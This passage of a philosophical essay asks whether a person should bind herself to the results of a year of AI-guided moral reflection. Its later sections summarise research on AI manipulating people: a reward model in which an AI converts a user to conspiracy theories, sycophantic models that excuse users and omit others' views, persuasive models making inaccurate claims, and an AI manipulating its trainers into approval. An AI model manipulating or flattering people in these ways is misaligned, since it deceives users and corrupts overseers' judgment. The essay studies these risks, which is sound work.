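American courts have also ruled on agreements made by people who later changed their minds without being ill. *Binding Future Selves* describes a Massachusetts case from 2000 in which a couple had frozen embryos during fertility treatment. The wife wrote on the clinic's form that the embryos should go to her if they separated, and the husband signed it. When they divorced, she wanted to use the remaining four and he objected. The court found no binding agreement, and added that it wouldn't have enforced even an unambiguous one if that meant making someone a parent against his will. A year later, New Jersey's highest court held that either partner could change their mind until the embryos were used or destroyed. In 2004 the Massachusetts court also refused to hold a woman to her agreement to help raise her former partner's child.

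The legal scholar Anthony Kronman had given a rationale for such decisions in 1983. An investor whose investment fails is disappointed but can still see why she agreed to it. Someone who has undergone a religious conversion may find that an earlier agreement no longer makes sense to her, and forcing her to carry it out could destroy her confidence that she can make lasting commitments. Kronman applied this mainly to contracts for personal services, and thought she might still have to pay compensation.

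*Binding Future Selves* objects that none of this shows why the later self should win. The husband was making a choice about parenthood both when he signed the form and when he objected. Franklin-Hall's account gives the reason the courts left out, which is that the husband's refusal revised his earlier view and he was answerable for it. But this explains only which wish now expresses his values, not what he owes his former wife, who had expected to be able to use the embryos.

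Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that changing one's mind is valuable in itself. People make commitments with limited knowledge and go on thinking afterwards, so they ought to keep revising their values, which Bagchi calls *persistent agency*. Someone who stopped would merely be holding on to a conception of the good that her former self had formed. Dori Kimel had argued that promises leave enough room for second thoughts, partly because people can attach conditions to them. Bagchi replies that such conditions cover changes in the world, not changes in the promiser. A friend who offers a lift from the airport can make an exception for a work emergency, but not for deciding that the passenger isn't worth the trouble.

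Bagchi thinks the law should leave room both for people who prefer a stable life and for those who prefer a changing one, and doesn't conclude that people may break their word whenever they like. American contract law leaves this room partly by refusing to let anyone sell themselves into slavery, and by usually making people who break a contract pay damages instead of forcing them to perform it.

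This argument is strongest where only the signer has a stake in the commitment, as in many Ulysses contracts. The young Russian could have protected his plan better by making a binding agreement with the peasants. They would then have had a claim that he couldn't cancel by losing his ideals, and his wife wouldn't have had to choose between his earlier and later wishes. But the older man would have had to give up the land because he owed it to the peasants, not because his younger self still had authority over him.

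## Why commit to moral reflection before knowing where it leads?

The young Russian knew what he was protecting, because he already held the ideals he was afraid of losing. Mara would be committing herself to values she doesn't have yet and can't describe. When she signs, she has only her present values to go by, and by those values children's hospitals look like the best use of the money.

### Choosing to become someone different

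The idea of a transformative experience, which Walsh applied to dementia, comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul's main example is becoming a parent. A childless person can't know what it will be like to love her own child, and once she does, she may rank almost everything else in her life differently. Religious conversion is another candidate. A year of moral reflection could also be transformative for Mara if it went deep enough.

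Choices like this are hard to make using standard decision theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If Mara can't tell what it would be like to care about fish, she may be unable to put a value on it. Even if she can, her later values may differ from her current ones, and the theory has no rule for which to use.

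Mara may be able to manage her ignorance by relying on reports from people who had spent a year with a similar adviser. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, whose example the encyclopedia describes, imagine a mystery box that everyone has enjoyed looking into, although nobody can describe what they saw. Looking seems sensible even so. Paul objects that a decision this personal should rest on the values a person assigns for herself, not on other people's testimony. The reports would also have a more basic flaw, because the people making them would be judging by the values they had ended up with.

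### Weighing present and future values

Richard Pettigrew spent more than ten years struggling to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might give him new values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person in this position should think of herself as a group of her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the whole group, like a chief executive who will later hand over to a successor. She should score each option by a weighted average of how much her different selves would value it, using her present beliefs about what is likely to happen.

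Pettigrew's blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) compares the weights a person gives her past, present and future selves to a moral duty. Mara owes her future selves some weight because her decision affects them, and she may owe some to past selves who made sacrifices for her. She can give her present self a bit more. None of this determines exactly how much weight each self should get.

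In Mara's case it makes no difference. When her ratings of the two grants first came up, they simply swapped places after the year of reflection. Suppose instead that if she never reflects, she keeps her values, pays for the hospitals and rates the result at 10, both now and later. If she reflects and the trustees pay for the fish, the result rates 2 by her present values and 9 by her new ones. If only these two selves count, and w is the weight on her present values, reflecting scores

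2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

| Weight on present values | Staying as she is | Reflecting and acting on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 |

Staying as she is wins at every weight, even if her present values count for nothing.

The method can also favour reflection. If the new rating were 12, reflecting would score 12 − 10w and would win whenever w, the weight on her present values, was below 0.2. Reflection might also leave her values unchanged but show her a hospital programme that does more good. If she rated that programme at 14 both before and after reflecting, her present and later selves would agree.

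But a rating of 9 measures only how well the fish grant satisfies the values Mara would have by then, not whether those values are better than her old ones. She might rate the grant at 9 because she has come to see how much suffering it leaves untouched. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she had never bothered. If her new standards are better, she would rate the novel lower because her standards had improved.

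A change for the worse can also score higher than no change. Suppose a pill would make Mara delighted by any use of the money, so that wasting it would rate 0 by her present values and 30 by her new ones. Taking the pill would score higher than staying as she is whenever her present values had less than two-thirds of the weight.

Pettigrew could resist this result, because the weights may depend partly on how closely the selves are connected, for instance by shared memories, beliefs and values. The self created by the pill might be so different that it would count for very little. But the same rule would give Mara's reflective self less weight the more reflection had changed her, so a profound moral discovery would count for less than a minor one.

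Pettigrew doubts that it makes sense to say that reflection improves values that are already rational. Would we judge the improvement "by the lights of the old values or the new ones"? Anyone who denies that there are objective values will find this hard to answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two other objections Paul has to the proposal. One is that it treats a person's future self like a stranger whose interests she must balance against her own, when the problem is how to see that self as hers. The other is that it needs a common scale, because averaging the new Mara's 9 and the old Mara's 10 makes no sense if they don't measure the same thing. Pettigrew suggests ways to match the scales, but philosophers haven't agreed that any of them works.

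The prediction that Mara will be glad she reflected can't replace the arithmetic. Pettigrew shows why with the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She should wait, even though if she conceived now she would love that child and wouldn't swap it for any other. Her gladness would come from an attachment that the choice itself created, and she would be just as glad of a child she had later.

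Pettigrew discusses a similar worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised in 2019 about nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice. If a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it only because of that change. Mara has the same problem if her main reason for signing is that she will approve afterwards.

### The case for committing

These calculations leave out the possibility that Mara is wrong about what matters. That possibility is central to *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). The essay argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided that the systems reflect carefully on ethics and change their values when they find good reason to. It is about civilisation as a whole and doesn't discuss Ulysses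 contracts, but it makes a strong case for accepting moral conclusions before anyone knows what they are, and most of its reasons could apply to Mara.

The essay's argument starts with the record of past societies, almost all of which practised systematic discrimination, started needless wars or tortured prisoners. It would be suspicious if ours were the first without a serious moral blind spot. The essay's candidate is the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about. Another is how we will treat digital minds, conscious software that could one day vastly outnumber humans. The treatment of farmed fish could well be a third.

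People might also find the right answer and not act on it. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they ought to give away most of their money, rarely change what they do. According to the essay, people tend to make the moral changes they mind least, so the errors that remain are probably the ones they most resist correcting. The essay compares giving humans a veto over much wiser AI systems to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Mara asks the trustees to ignore her later objections for much the same reason.

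Another reason to commit is that values will drift over long periods whether or not anyone wants them to. The only way to prevent this is to lock in today's values, which would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. The essay argues that if values are going to change anyway, it is better to guide them with careful reasoning than to leave the outcome to whichever values happen to spread best.

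The last reason comes from the essay's argument that if further reflection would lead someone to adopt an aim, she already has a reason to pursue it. For example, someone who is about to drink poison without knowing it already has a reason not to, because she wouldn't want to drink it if she knew.

The essay's author guesses that a future shaped by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10 per cent of the value of one shaped by the right values, and that a future guided by no moral view would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise future.

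The historical argument gives Mara a strong reason to doubt her present values, but a weaker reason to trust any particular way of replacing them. Aristotle spent his life reflecting and still defended slavery. The chess comparison is also limited, because Carlsen's results show that he should overrule the beginner, while ethics has no comparable results to show whose judgement is better. Value drift matters less to Mara than to a civilisation planning for millions of years, because she could give all the money away this month.

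The guesses about future value also give a reason not to commit too early. The essay illustrates them with two theories of population ethics. Under the first, the goal is to maximise total happiness. Under the second, an extra life is good only if it is happy enough. The best possible world under the first theory might be bad under the second, if it contained huge numbers of barely happy people. A binding promise to follow the conclusions of moral reflection could waste nearly everything if the reflection made a mistake that large.

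Bentham's Bulldog would therefore hand over most decisions only under demanding conditions:

- There is strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims. It could come from their good behaviour in important situations where they could misbehave, or from research into their inner workings.
- They are good at philosophy and want to find the truth. Professional philosophers could judge whether the systems are better at it than the best humans.
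- They have stable preferences, which current systems lack, and change them only for good reasons.
- They remain willing to change their values and don't lock them in without strong grounds.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most of them.
- They have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making major decisions with their advice.

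According to the essay, humans would ideally also keep a legal way to take back control if the handover came early. Mara's agreement has no such provision, since the trustees must ignore her objections. So although the essay gives the same reason as Mara for not wanting a veto, it doesn't support the agreement as she wrote it.

### What if she only cares about the children?

Some people may not care about doing whatever turns out to be right. An environmentalist may want forests to survive and have no interest in whether some other goal is morally better. Philosophers call this caring about the good *de re*, which means caring about particular good things. Caring about the good *de dicto* means caring about whatever is good, even before knowing what it is. If Mara simply wants sick children to get better, a proof that fish matter more may not motivate her.

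Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal for people like this. Ordinary human values could govern Earth and the space around it, while reflective AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people would get nearly everything they wanted, because they don't much mind what happens in distant galaxies. This is a clever solution for a civilisation, but it doesn't help Mara, who cares how all of the fund is spent. She could split it, but every dollar for fish would be a dollar less for children.

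The essay also argues that few people are in this position, since those who believe in moral facts usually care about them. Any moral facts would be facts about what people ought to care about, so people whose concerns conflict with them should change what they care about. If there are no moral facts, the AI systems would look for a compromise between human values. For example, a theory that half of humanity would accept after ideal reflection would get half the votes in a kind of parliament.

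Mara might still worry that reflection would make her values more consistent than she wants. Perhaps she favours children over fish without a consistent principle, and likes it that way. The essay answers that if rationality requires consistency, she should welcome the change, and if it doesn't, an AI that is good at philosophy won't insist on it. This assumes that good philosophy will settle how much consistency Mara should want, even if there are no moral facts to guide it.

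### Is there an answer waiting for her?

The person with the poisoned drink wants to stay alive. Reflection would show her that she was making a mistake by a standard she already accepts, whereas Mara's reflection might change the standard she judges by.

One way to close this gap is to say that something is valuable for Mara if she would value it after an ideal process of reflection. Then her present opinion could be wrong even if there were no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to this view but came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard, because it is so hard to say which process is ideal.

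Suppose the ideal process just gives Mara all the relevant facts. She would then know what each grant would do, but she would still have to decide how much relief for fish is worth as much as one child's recovery, because the facts don't determine that. Her answer might depend on which books she read first, and nothing in the facts would show which order was right.

She could choose a process she trusts, but she may be torn about methods as well. It isn't obvious why her views about how to reflect should take priority over her views about hospitals. If a method implied that she should give up something she loved, she might reasonably doubt the method.

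Carlsmith points out that it is circular for a person to choose whichever process of reflection her ideally reflective self would choose, like holding a vote under the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. It also isn't enough that she approves of a process after going through it, because effective brainwashing would produce the same approval.

The view may still work if most sensible processes of reflection reach the same conclusions. Even when they don't, they may rule out some of the same options. For example, none of the people Mara might plausibly become would want to burn the money. Carlsmith suggests treating these possible selves as advisers whom a person can trust to different degrees, but who have only the authority that person gives them. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* quotes Carlsmith's conclusion that "you must actively create yourself,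 often in the here and now".

Imagine that Mara's adviser can simulate her year of reflection a hundred times, changing the order of the arguments and the examples she meets. If 95 of the simulated Maras choose the fish, she has a good reason to take the fish seriously, though she may still say no. But if 40 choose fish, 35 choose hospitals and 25 choose malaria nets, her reflection has no consistent result. The agreement still requires the trustees to send the money to whichever cause she chooses after reflecting. They would be binding her to a choice that depended on the order of the arguments and the examples she happened to meet in the one year she actually lived through.

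### How much to leave open

Gloor describes a range of strategies for someone about to reflect. At the *conservative* end, the person has made up her mind and guards her views against change. At the *open-minded* end, she tries to learn as much as she can without favouring any view, and hopes the right answers will become clear. Gloor thinks both extremes are unwise for most people and that no point in between is best for everyone. Even an open-minded person has to start settling questions eventually, or her reflection will never produce a result.

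Gloor argues that leaving everything to reflection is still a substantive choice, because somebody has to decide how the reflection will work. If Mara thinks alone for a year, loneliness may affect her conclusions. If she invites friends, she may drift towards their values. Even Gloor's imagined ideal setting could influence people's conclusions, because the outside world is on pause. With nobody urgently needing help, people may be less likely to devote themselves to an urgent cause than they would be in ordinary life.

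Mara has to make these decisions before she has reflected. If she is competent to make them, she may also be competent to settle some moral questions now. She has known for years what it means to her when a child recovers, but she has never spent a year with an AI adviser. If she left everything to the process, she would become someone who trusts it more than her own convictions. That could be right for her, but it wouldn't be a neutral choice.

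Gloor lists good and bad reasons for deferring to moral reflection and for holding on to a current conviction. Deferring makes sense for someone who has tried to form a view and is still unsure, or who suspects that she doesn't yet understand the options. It makes less sense to defer just because other people disagree with her, or because she assumes that nothing matters without moral facts. She has a good reason to keep a conviction if she understands the alternatives well enough to make their supporters' case convincingly, or if she fears that reflection could carry her away and make her lose something precious. But she shouldn't keep it simply because she thinks nobody can be wrong about their own values.

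She can also hold firm views on some questions while leaving others open. One commenter asked Gloor how anyone could safely form moral convictions while still so confused about consciousness. Gloor agreed that it makes sense to leave consciousness for later, but thought some people could decide now how much to live for others and how much for themselves.

This suits Mara quite well. She might be certain that she wants to give the money to those who need help, but unsure whether fish are conscious and how badly they suffer. If she were just as certain about the hospitals, she would have little to gain from a verdict commitment and something important to lose. But she drew up the agreement because she suspects her upbringing has influenced her too much, so Gloor's view gives her a good reason to reconsider the hospitals, though less reason to promise in advance to pay for whatever she ends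 up preferring.

### May she refuse to change?

Even if reflection would make Mara a better person, she may not owe it to anyone. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people have a right not to undergo transformative experiences, including ones that would do them good. Samuel is 17 and could skip his last year of school to start university early. Silver thinks his parents would wrong him by making him go, even if he would end up happier. The reason is that people's values are their own partly because they helped shape them, and they are entitled to stand by those values.

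Farbod Akhlaghi had already defended the opposite right, to make a transformative choice and discover who one will become. If people have both rights, Mara's family generally shouldn't stop her from starting her year of reflection, and nobody should force her to start it.

Silver accepts that the right not to change has limits. A bully may forfeit it because the way he lives now violates other people's rights, and a person may sometimes be obliged to waive it when enough is at stake. The argument about moral blind spots can draw on these limits. If Mara were responsible for keeping fish in terrible conditions, "this is who I am" would be a poor excuse for refusing to think about it, though it would be a better one if she were only deciding how to give her money away.

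By signing, she might also waive the right, at least for the year of reflection. But Silver bases the right on her authorship of her values, and she is still their author after she signs. If she wanted to leave halfway through, the trustees would need a reason beyond her signature to keep her there.

### If there are moral facts

The answer changes if reflection can discover what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew considers the view that a change in a person's values is a change in her beliefs about what is objectively valuable. His example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and now wants to study particle physics. On this view, she has become more confident that a life in physics is more worthwhile.

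Mara's 2 and 9 would then be two estimates of the same thing, so she shouldn't divide the weight between them as if they were the wishes of two people. She should use her present beliefs, after taking account of what she can learn from the beliefs she would have later. A forecaster likewise takes account of a colleague's prediction of rain if the colleague has a good record.

How far Mara should move depends on how reliable the reflection is. The calculation follows an example that Pettigrew borrows from the philosophers Titelbaum and Kopec, in which nine out of ten people in a room reason their way to the truth. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that hospitals are the better cause, and then learns that a year of reflection would lead her to prefer fish. If reflection of this kind gets the right answer nine times out of ten, the chance that hospitals are better after all is

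(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

She should now be evenly split. If reflection were right 99 times out of 100, her confidence in hospitals should drop to about 8 per cent. If it were right only half the time, she should stay at 90 per cent.

This makes reflection much more attractive, but it also makes the contract less necessary. If Mara trusts the process and hears a reliable prediction of its result, she can change her mind immediately. She would need the trustees only if she expected to know what was right and still not do it. That is closer to Nora's problem than to a conflict between old and new values.

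In Titelbaum and Kopec's example, everybody knows how reliable the reasoners are, but we have no answer key for checking moral reflection. Agreement might be indirect evidence of reliability. Gloor thinks that if there are moral facts of the kind that matter in practice, careful and well-informed thinkers should eventually converge on them. Mara could compare the results of her simulated years, or consult several advisers. Bentham's Bulldog similarly proposes that governments might act only on plans that the leading AI systems from different companies all accept, with investigators checking for collusion. Even without collusion, systems trained on much the same human writing might agree because they learned the same mistake.

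There may also be moral facts about some of Mara's questions and not others. Pettigrew rejects the view that all value is objective, while granting that some of it is. Most people agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. It is much harder to believe there is a fact about whether a life among books is better than one in nature, and by exactly how much. Reflection might reveal that fish suffering matters a great deal without revealing a correct way to divide 100 million dollars.

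Mara could behave as if there were moral facts, just in case, but that possibility gives her a stronger reason to reflect if she is undecided than if she is already devoted to the hospitals. How much stronger depends on how likely she thinks it is that such facts exist. Gloor pictures the moral options as mountains. Someone who sees only fog should keep looking, because there may turn out to be a single peak. Someone who sees several peaks and doesn't care which one she climbs also has nothing to lose by looking again. But someone who has already found a peak she wants to give her life to does have something to lose by going back to look for another. Gloor compares her to a marathon runner who knows that sprinters are fit too, and who isn't making a mistake by continuing to train for marathons.

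She can't find out before signing which situation she is in, but an agreement could allow for each of them. Bentham's Bulldog praises a passage in which Anthropic hopes that its AI model Claude will follow the true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow the consensus that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorse. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the ideals in Anthropic's document, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

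With instructions like these, someone has to work out which condition holds. The essay proposes asking the AI, once people have good grounds to trust its philosophical ability. Mara's trustees would then rely on her adviser both for the verdict and for the claim that it is more than the adviser's opinion.

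## How can one tell reasoned value change from steering by an AI?

Suppose the year is over and Mara now cares more about fish than about hospitals. She understands her old view and can say why she gave it up, so she is answerable for the change. But she might be able to explain herself just as well if a skilful persuader had changed her mind. The trustees would have to look at how the change came about to find out whether she reasoned her way to the new view or the adviser led her there.

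### Three people who come to love jazz

In the post series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that some ways of changing a person's values are legitimate and others aren't, whatever the new values are. Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where an institution's legitimacy depends on its procedures.

Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but most people would want to prevent only Elsa's change.

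Ammann explains the difference in terms of self-determination. Daniel chose to begin and could have slowed down, stopped or changed direction at any point. The cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to do any of these, even if she went to the first meetings freely. Finley's case is less clear. A recommendation algorithm keeps showing Finley jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody used force, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz, the company runs the algorithm for profit, and feeds like this can be hard to stop watching.

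Ammann admits that self-determination doesn't settle every case and that legitimacy may come in degrees. The account still needs testing on cases such as parenting and education. Some changes are dangerous to stop halfway, like crossing a rope bridge. A person might want such a change beforehand and endorse it on reflection, even though she couldn't interrupt it. Ammann takes this objection seriously but would rather miss some good changes than give up the requirement that people be able to interrupt them. A button that made everyone in the world peaceful would fail this requirement unless people could back out.

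This is awkward for Mara, because her contract removes the power to stop the process, which helped make Daniel's change acceptable. She gave up that power voluntarily, but the trustees could hold her to the full year even after she asks to stop.

Ammann's second danger is that AI may block legitimate changes in values. A school that wants educated students may start measuring grades. Everyone then focuses on grades, stops noticing curiosity and wisdom, and loses the chance to discover that grades were a poor measure. AI can make this worse by pursuing the measure more efficiently. It can also block changes in a single person's values. If George asks an assistant for a new hobby and it matches its suggestions to the values he already has, he may never come across the hobby that would have changed him. An adviser that judged every argument by Mara's present concern for children would never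 steer her towards fish, but it would also stop her from learning why fish might matter.

### Rewarding an AI for changing people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Researchers often model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, in which the AI repeatedly takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic reward* version lets the scoring change too. It has five parts:

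- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each one is a θ.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T, the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- R_θ, the scores that a person in state of mind θ would give to each step.

Because T includes the person's state of mind, the AI's actions can alter the standard by which she will judge it.

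In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's natural self rates being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at +100, and he reverts to his natural self if the AI stops showing them. Suppose Bob's natural self rates doing nothing at 0 and the AI runs for three days.

| Whose preferences set the score | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories every day |
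|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start (θ₀) | 0 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's on each day (θₜ) | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end (θ₃) | 0 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's current approval on each day will convert him, because two good days outweigh one bad one. If it maximises his final approval instead, it will convert him even if it runs for only one day.

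Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him here. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one, and would draw him back in if he ever stopped believing. The rule also doesn't always prevent the AI from changing people. Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

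Developers already use methods that resemble these rules. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximising current approval. Many chatbots learn from people's ratings of finished answers. This is closer to maximising final approval, and it can reward answers that flatter the rater or hide weaknesses. Making the AI plan only one step ahead would rule out slow manipulation, but it would still reward clickbait, which gets an immediate click even though it later loses the user's trust.

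Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find problems with all of them. Their most cautious rule lets the AI act only if the person would rate the action at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Neither version of Bob could then complain, but often the AI could do nothing. For instance, it could not lead Mara from hospitals to fish, because the present Mara would rate that result lower than the result of inaction.

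The numbers alone can't show which changes are good. Suppose the AI makes Bob practise the piano, which he hates until he learns to love it. Every figure in the table could stay the same, though many people would now approve of the AI's influence.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model but think the cautious rule would too often lead to inaction. Since AI will influence people's preferences anyway, they propose limits on how it may do so. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and limit how much conflict an AI may create between these layers over time. An AI that helped a woman earn more for her family in a way that left her no time to see them could break this limit. Another limit requires that she not regret the path too much when she looks back from the end. A fully converted Bob would easily meet this requirement,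 so the proposal depends on its further limits on manipulation and false belief. Their proposal is a sketch, and nobody can yet measure these quantities well enough to run such a system.

### What conversations with AI have done

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied flattery by having people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. The table also includes the experiment by Teng and colleagues on morally dubious acts.

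| Experiment | People and comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect | How people took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 UK adults, some in a control group with no persuasive conversation | Opinions moved 9.4 points out of 100 in the average condition | 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month | They talked for nine minutes on average, longer than their fee required |
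| Teng and colleagues | 53 young adults in Hong Kong, who also had neutral chats | On a nine-point scale, harsh ratings fell by 0.5 and lenient ones rose by 1.3 | Both shifts remained two weeks later | They found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | 800 people, who talked to either a flattering or a non-flattering model | On seven-point scales, flattery made people 1.0 point surer they were right and 0.5 points less willing to make amends | Measured only straight after the chat | They rated the flattering model higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again |

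The political result is the most secure, because the sample is very large and the control group shows what would have happened without the persuasion. Conversation with the model moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model did. But the participants were paid, and it is unclear how many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

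Teng and colleagues' result needs more caution. Their chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when a rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer twice, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. The neutral chats were about topics such as whether people preferred cats or dogs, so the experiment can't show what a balanced discussion of the same acts would have done. The change may also have been shallow, since people's views on how severely to punish the acts shifted much less consistently.

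The effects may also fade faster when nobody has told the AI to persuade, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

### Reasons, flattery and falsehood

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral outlook worked worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point of opinion change. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of further change.

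The more facts the models offered, the less accurate those facts tended to be, so people may not have been responding only to good evidence. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

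The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, true or not. So fact-checking Mara's adviser would catch only some kinds of steering. The models in these experiments had a side before the conversation started. An adviser with a side could tell her only true things about fish and leave out everything that favoured hospitals.

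Flattery works differently, by making people surer of what they already think. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 51 per cent of the cases where the forum had decided that they had, the models told them they weren't at fault. The flattering model in the experiments also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and said less about their point of view, so it misled by omission as well as by praise. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to three experiments and 2,405 people. Mara might very much enjoy a year with an adviser like this, but it would tell her that she had been right about hospitals all along and might never lead her to the fish.

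Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such patterns in ordinary use. The team, which included staff at Anthropic, had AI models screen and rate 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One scale measures how far users hand moral judgment to the AI. At the lowest level, the AI helps users clarify their own values. At the moderate level, users ask it questions such as whether they are good people, and at the severe level they tell it things like "I only trust your ethical guidance". Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

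Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues found that some people regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, and some complained that "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed case in which someone's value judgments had become distorted, but a single transcript would rarely reveal one, because the person would have to notice the distortion, come back and tell the chatbot.

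### Which future opinions deserve trust?

Mara's adviser might predict early on what she will think at the end of the year. Whether she should adopt that opinion right away depends on how she would come to hold it. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, discusses this issue.

Demski says that Alice *endorses* Bob's opinions if she expects to adopt them once she learns what they are. For example, if she hears that Bob puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent, she will put it at 70 per cent too. Some theories of rationality require people to endorse all their own future opinions. Demski finds this unrealistic, because people forget things, get tired and get drunk.

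An AI that tried to win as much endorsement as possible would probably succeed by exploiting a flaw in how people decide whom to trust. Demski would instead have it aim at *legitimacy*, meaning reasoning that people would be right to endorse. If an AI trusted all its own future beliefs, knowing that its trainers would shape them, it would count their approval as evidence that it had acted well, even if it had manipulated them into approving of the manipulation. An AI that discounted beliefs produced by manipulation could still learn from predicted feedback, as if from "a phone call from the future", while screening out calls from corrupted futures.

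Mara could screen forecasts of her own preferences in the same way. A forecast that she will prefer fish after weighing good evidence gives her some reason to prefer fish now, but a forecast that she will prefer fish after a lonely year with an adviser that argues only for fish does not.

Demski doubts that any simple theory captures legitimate reasoning, and lists dozens of signs of it. For example, many people find the assumptions credible, the argument survives attempts to refute it, and no equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. Other signs are that several independent lines of reasoning agree, and that whoever produced them wasn't aiming at a particular answer. Demski hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would work with people to improve it, so that errors shrank over time. One reply to the essay points out that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict,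 and that refining them from different starting points could produce different results.

Some ideas might be dangerous even to consider. A value system could be so catchy that most people who thought about it adopted it permanently, even though it was far worse than what they would have reached through careful reflection. It would spread especially well if its followers believed they should never consider anything else. An advanced AI could search for such ideas by testing them on simulated people. Mara's need to hear enough unfamiliar views to find a good one therefore conflicts with her need to avoid these traps, and she can't recognise a trap by thinking it over. She can't just avoid catchy ideas either, since the best ones may also be catchy.

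To guard against steering, the adviser could test arguments on simulated Maras and report only those that convinced them for good reasons, although somebody would have to decide which reasons were good. It might be easier to check whether a convinced Mara could still be talked out of her new view. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique, might one day show her that a value system has some feature she wants without revealing the system itself. She could also refuse to hear any view that requires its followers to stop listening to others, though that rule might miss a subtler trap.

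### An adviser for the person she hopes to become

An adviser tailored to Mara may also attribute ideals to her that she rejects. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an AI with two models of its user, one of who she is now and one of who she hopes to become. Its advice is meant to close the gap between them. When it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals, she answers that they aren't hers.

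Lang calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. If the adviser "drops anchor" and sticks to its models, it may hold her to values she has outgrown. If it "chases the horizon" and accepts whatever she now says, it may help her make excuses. Lang offers three possible explanations for her answer: the models were wrong from the start, she has really changed, or she is giving in to temptation or misreading herself.

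A reasoned change of values can sound identical to a rationalization. Lang discusses someone who accepts utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall, and then rejects it as too demanding when an AI tells him what the theory requires. He may have learned something about morality, or he may have gone from finding the theory hard to live by to calling it false.

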